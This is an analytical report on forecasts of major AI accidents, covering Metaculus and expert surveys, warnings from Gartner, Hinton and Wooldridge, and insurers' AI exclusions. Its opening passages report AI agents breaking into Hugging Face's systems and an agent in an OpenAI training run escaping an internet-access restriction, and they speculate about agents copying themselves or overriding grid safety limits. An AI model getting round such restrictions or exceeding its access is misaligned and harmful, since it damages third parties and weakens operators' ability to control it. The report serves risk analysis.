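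But the agents were trying only to finish their tasks, not searching for the worst possible outcome as an attacker would. Such an agent picks the action most useful for its task. If usefulness is unrelated to harm, that action is no worse on average than a random accident.

That condition often fails. Getting past a security barrier is useful to an agent because it gives access to more systems, and it is harmful for the same reason. An agent may also carry out many actions before one works. If it performs every action it considers, it will perform the most harmful of them, as an attacker would. So the accidents an agent causes should tend to fall between random faults and deliberate attacks in severity, and closer to attacks when the agent has many attempts.

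Several things limited the damage in July. The agents had no known goal of destroying data or prolonging the disruption. OpenAI ran the computers they worked on, so it could shut them down once it knew what was happening. Hugging Face's customers could also do without it for a while, unlike the customers of a power grid or a payment system.

OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, and by then the victim had already disclosed it. Tighter controls did not end the problem. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

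An operator that can pause its agents can keep T small if it notices the failure in time and the agents run only on computers it controls. That protection would weaken if an agent copied itself elsewhere or treated the repair as an obstacle to its task. No one has reported that the July agents did either.

The same behaviour would be more dangerous inside a utility. An agent told to keep power stations running at full output might try to change a safety limit that got in the way. This could cause a blackout, even if that was not its goal, and could damage equipment that shutting down the agent would not repair.

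## What do forecasters and insurers expect?

Many forecasters who give a probability think AI will more likely than not cause a serious disaster, but they disagree about whether it will happen by 2032 or closer to 2050. Fewer have forecast larger disasters, and most of those forecasts include deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Insurers worry most about a single fault that causes thousands of customers to claim at once. Some have moved to exclude AI from their policies, but this is weak evidence that a failure could be catastrophic for a whole country.

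### Warnings without a probability

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (12 February 2026) is the forecast that most closely describes an engineering accident. Gartner expects the shutdown by 2028, in a system that uses AI to run physical equipment. Its analyst Wam Voster argues that even developers cannot always predict how a model will respond to a small change in its settings, so "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" could cause the next great failure. In Gartner's example, a model that balances a power grid wrongly classifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions.

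Gartner gives no probability and sets no minimum duration, cost or number of people affected, so a shutdown could fulfill its prediction without being a catastrophe. If a wrong AI setting had caused the FAA's brief ground stop in November 2026, the prediction would arguably have come true with a loss near the bottom of the first tier. Gartner also says that modern power networks rely on AI for real-time balancing, but published industry accounts mostly describe tools that advise staff.

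Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in the Guardian in February 2026 that AI could have a disaster like the 1937 burning of the airship Hindenburg. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on". According to a summary of the Guardian article on the blog elmerdata.ai, he called a public catastrophe "very plausible" because companies release products before they understand the products' limits. His scenarios include a fatal update to driverless cars and a financial collapse like that of the British bank Barings.

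Wooldridge uses fairly small events as comparisons. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, too few to reach the first tier, and Barings collapsed in 1995 after losing about 1.3 billion dollars, just enough to reach it. He worries that one visible accident could destroy public confidence, which can happen even when the loss is modest.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," in an interview published on 3 November 2026. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton repeated the warning to Channel 4 News later that month. His evidence was the recent series of break-ins by AI agents, which he compared with the Three Mile Island accident.

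Hinton's main example is an AI-powered attack on the energy system that causes a massive brownout (a partial loss of supply), as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Landymore presents this and a collapse of the financial system as one event. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes the financial failure as a separate, week-long incident and does not give its cause. Landymore adds that an AI might act on its own, which would make the attack an accident. Hinton gave no probability in either account and thought that "we could recover from it".

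The comparison with Chernobyl leaves it unclear how large a disaster he expects. About 30 people died within months of that accident, while a 2005 United Nations study projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. A week without payments might reach the second tier, although a brownout might not reach the first.

### The argument from trains and aircraft

In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, published in June 2025, GitHub software engineer Sean Goedecke argued from the history of railways and aviation. By his account, the first public passenger locomotive ran in September 1825, and the first mass-casualty railway disaster came about 17 years later, when at least fifty people died on a train to Paris. The first passenger flight was in 1908, and 11 years later an airliner broke up on its way to Milan, killing all twelve passengers. For language models, he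 counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He does not give a date for their first disaster, but the same intervals would put it between 2033 and 2039.

Two cases are too few to predict a date, and the number of people using a technology probably matters more than the number of years. ChatGPT gained users far faster than early railways gained passengers, which suggests a shorter wait. The comparison also gives little information about the largest possible accident. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two airliners on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. No aviation accident in more than a century of passenger flights has reached the second tier by deaths, mainly because an aircraft carries only a few hundred people.

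Goedecke thinks an AI agent will probably be involved, because other uses of AI leave a person to take the final action. His best guess is an AI version of Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayment from many welfare recipients and led to several suicides. A government or company might connect an agent to a system for debts, health cover or tenancies, and the agent could then deny treatment or evict people in large numbers. Such harm would build up slowly across many victims, so it might never count as a single disaster under the state laws. He thought an AI pursuing its own goals was unlikely to contribute, since AI companies had so far succeeded in releasing safe models. The break-ins of 2026 make that assumption look weaker.

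### Forecasts with a number

On the website Metaculus, volunteers estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their answers. One question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. When 135 people had answered, the combined estimate was 75%. Their average was 64%, so a minority thought such an event much less likely. By October 2025 the combined estimate had risen to 80%.

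The rules exclude some of the accidents discussed here. According to *probability of ai caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a disaster counts only if the AI behaved unexpectedly, nobody ordered it to cause the disaster, and human negligence, such as poor monitoring, was not the cause. Gartner's misplaced decimal might therefore not count. Investigators find some human carelessness behind most accidents, so the question's judges could have trouble deciding whether even a clear disaster qualifies.

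A companion question on Metaculus has a higher threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The forecast rose from 25% to 40% by October 2025, but only about 40 people had answered.

If such events happen at random, an 80% chance of at least one before 2032 implies about 1.6 expected events, and a 40% chance implies about 0.5. Together, the forecasts imply that almost a third of serious disasters would also pass the higher threshold. If deaths followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3, only 5% of serious disasters would kill ten times as many people, and even fewer would cost 200 times as much. The estimate for the larger event would then be about 8%. For it to be 40%, the exponent for deaths would have to be about 0.5, a heavier tail than in nearly all the data on blackouts and cyber losses. Forecasters may expect AI accidents to differ from past ones, or the two groups of forecasters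 may contain different people.

In October 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. Under the market's rules, each death counts as $10 million, only direct damage counts, and the disaster has to result from the AI's own decisions, actions or output. Manifold's estimates for larger disasters are less reliable. The LessWrong post found traders giving 56% to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people but 55% to one that kills at least 1,000. These estimates are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each of those markets had fewer than 15 traders.

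Only one of these forecasts has resolved, and it was about an attack, not an accident. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. They gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen. That is little evidence of skill, since almost any low estimate would have looked right.

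### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the general public. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies an overall probability of roughly 16% to 18% by that year.

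This is far below the 80% on Metaculus for nearly the same period, even though the institute also counts attacks. The financial thresholds probably explain part of the gap. An AI failure that killed nobody but cost 7 billion dollars, Anderson's estimate for the Microsoft outage, would meet the Metaculus threshold but not the institute's. The forecasts would be consistent if most of the disasters that Metaculus forecasters expect are expensive outages with few deaths, but the two groups may also just disagree.

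The institute's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They did not divide the probability between the two, so we cannot tell how much of the 62% or 70% reflects the risk of accidents.

One large survey partly separates accidents from deliberate misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of loss, or an equally grave harm of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave a 21% chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no new precautions,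 and about a 17% chance that misalignment, or AI with unintended goals, would do so. Their estimates fell to 12% and 9% if organisations took practical precautions.

These experts rated deliberate harm as only slightly more likely than accidents. They put a third category, dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and it includes both misuse and accidents. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the institute's survey, whose forecasts implied a lower chance of any AI event killing even 50 people by 2031. The experts' estimates may be higher because Saeri and colleagues included non-financial harms, or because experts gave high answers about the risks they work on.

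Forecasts for the top tier do not separate accidents from misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Such an event would kill over 800 million people, about 80 times the threshold for a global catastrophe. In October 2024, forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) estimated that if a catastrophe of that size happened, there was a 30% chance that AI would be the cause, with a range of 10% to 67%. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) collected six estimates of the chance of an AI calamity that might precede an existential one, which ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

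| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Confined to accidents? | Lowest tier that would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Infrastructure shutdown in a G20 country | 2028 | None given | Yes | No minimum |
| Wooldridge | Hindenburg-style disaster | None | None given | Mostly | About the first |
| Hinton | "Chernobyl", perhaps a grid attack | End of 2027 | None given | No | Unclear |
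| Goedecke | First mass-casualty language-model disaster | None | None given | Mostly | First or below |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars | Before 2032 | 80% | Yes | First |
| Manifold | 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars | End of 2030 | 71% | Mostly | First |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars | End of 2050 | 62% to 70% | No | First |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars | Before 2032 | 40% | Yes | About the second |
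| Saeri and colleagues | Misalignment: a million deaths or 100 billion dollars | 2030 | About 17% | Mostly | Second |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% to 10% | No | Third |
| Metaculus | AI as the cause, if 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 30% | No | Third |

At least six of these eleven forecasts, and perhaps Hinton's too, could come true with a serious disaster or something smaller. Four require something larger, and only two of those are mainly about accidents. One of the two draws on about 40 forecasters, and the other counts political harms as well as deaths and financial losses.

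### Why insurers fear many claims at once

An insurer can usually survive one enormous claim, because each policy has a limit and a reinsurer may pay part of it. But policy limits do not cap the number of customers who claim at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company whose AI agent gave wrong prices or diagnoses, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

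Suppose an insurer has n customers, each with a probability p of making a claim of size c in a given year. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' claims, the standard deviation of the total is

σ = c × √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a 1 million dollar claim, expects to pay 100 million dollars a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 million, so a year costing more than 150 million is extremely rare. A correlation of 0.01 between claims raises the standard deviation tenfold, to about 100 million. In the extreme case, a single shared fault has a 1% chance each year of causing all 10,000 claims. The average is still 100 million, but the insurer owes 10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

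### What insurers have excluded

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for now. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings, offered American insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

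Older exclusions matter more for the largest accidents. Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from failures of the power grid, telephone networks or the internet's main lines when the customer does not control them. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has also required its cyber insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, but that rule does not apply to accidents.

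*Cloud Down*, a 2018 report by Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimated that losing one of the top three cloud providers in the United States for three to six days would cost 6.9 to 14.7 billion dollars. Insurers would pay 1.5 to 2.8 billion of that, about a fifth. Companies now spend several times as much on cloud services as they did then, but even if the loss had grown fivefold, the higher figure would be about 74 billion dollars, still below the second tier.

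*Counting the Cost*, a 2017 report by Lloyd's and the risk firm Cyence, estimated that an extreme cloud failure caused by hackers would cost 53 billion dollars on average and could cost as much as 121 billion. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, hackers attack a payment system, which costs the world economy 3.5 trillion dollars over five years. Like the Lloyd's blackout scenario, these scenarios show how costly a long disruption could be, but they don't show that an accident could cause one that long.

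### What an exclusion reveals

An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want to cover a risk at the price its customers would pay. The insurer may fear a huge loss, but it may also lack data, dislike vague legal wording, or want to sell that cover separately for more money. A broad AI exclusion also rules out small claims, such as those over a chatbot's false statement about a customer.

A loss can also ruin insurers without being a national catastrophe. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that customers worldwide paid about $15 billion for cyber insurance in 2024. If insurers paid a fifth of the total loss, as in *Cloud Down*, a $75 billion outage would use up a year of those premiums but still fall below the second tier. Insurers therefore have reason to refuse to cover failures much smaller than a national catastrophe.

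The exclusion for infrastructure failure is more informative, because cyber insurers adopted it knowing that a long blackout would affect nearly all their customers in a region at once. But it also makes their forecasts of insured losses less useful for judging the worst accidents. These forecasts can leave out most of the damage from a failed power grid, the kind of accident most likely to reach the second tier.
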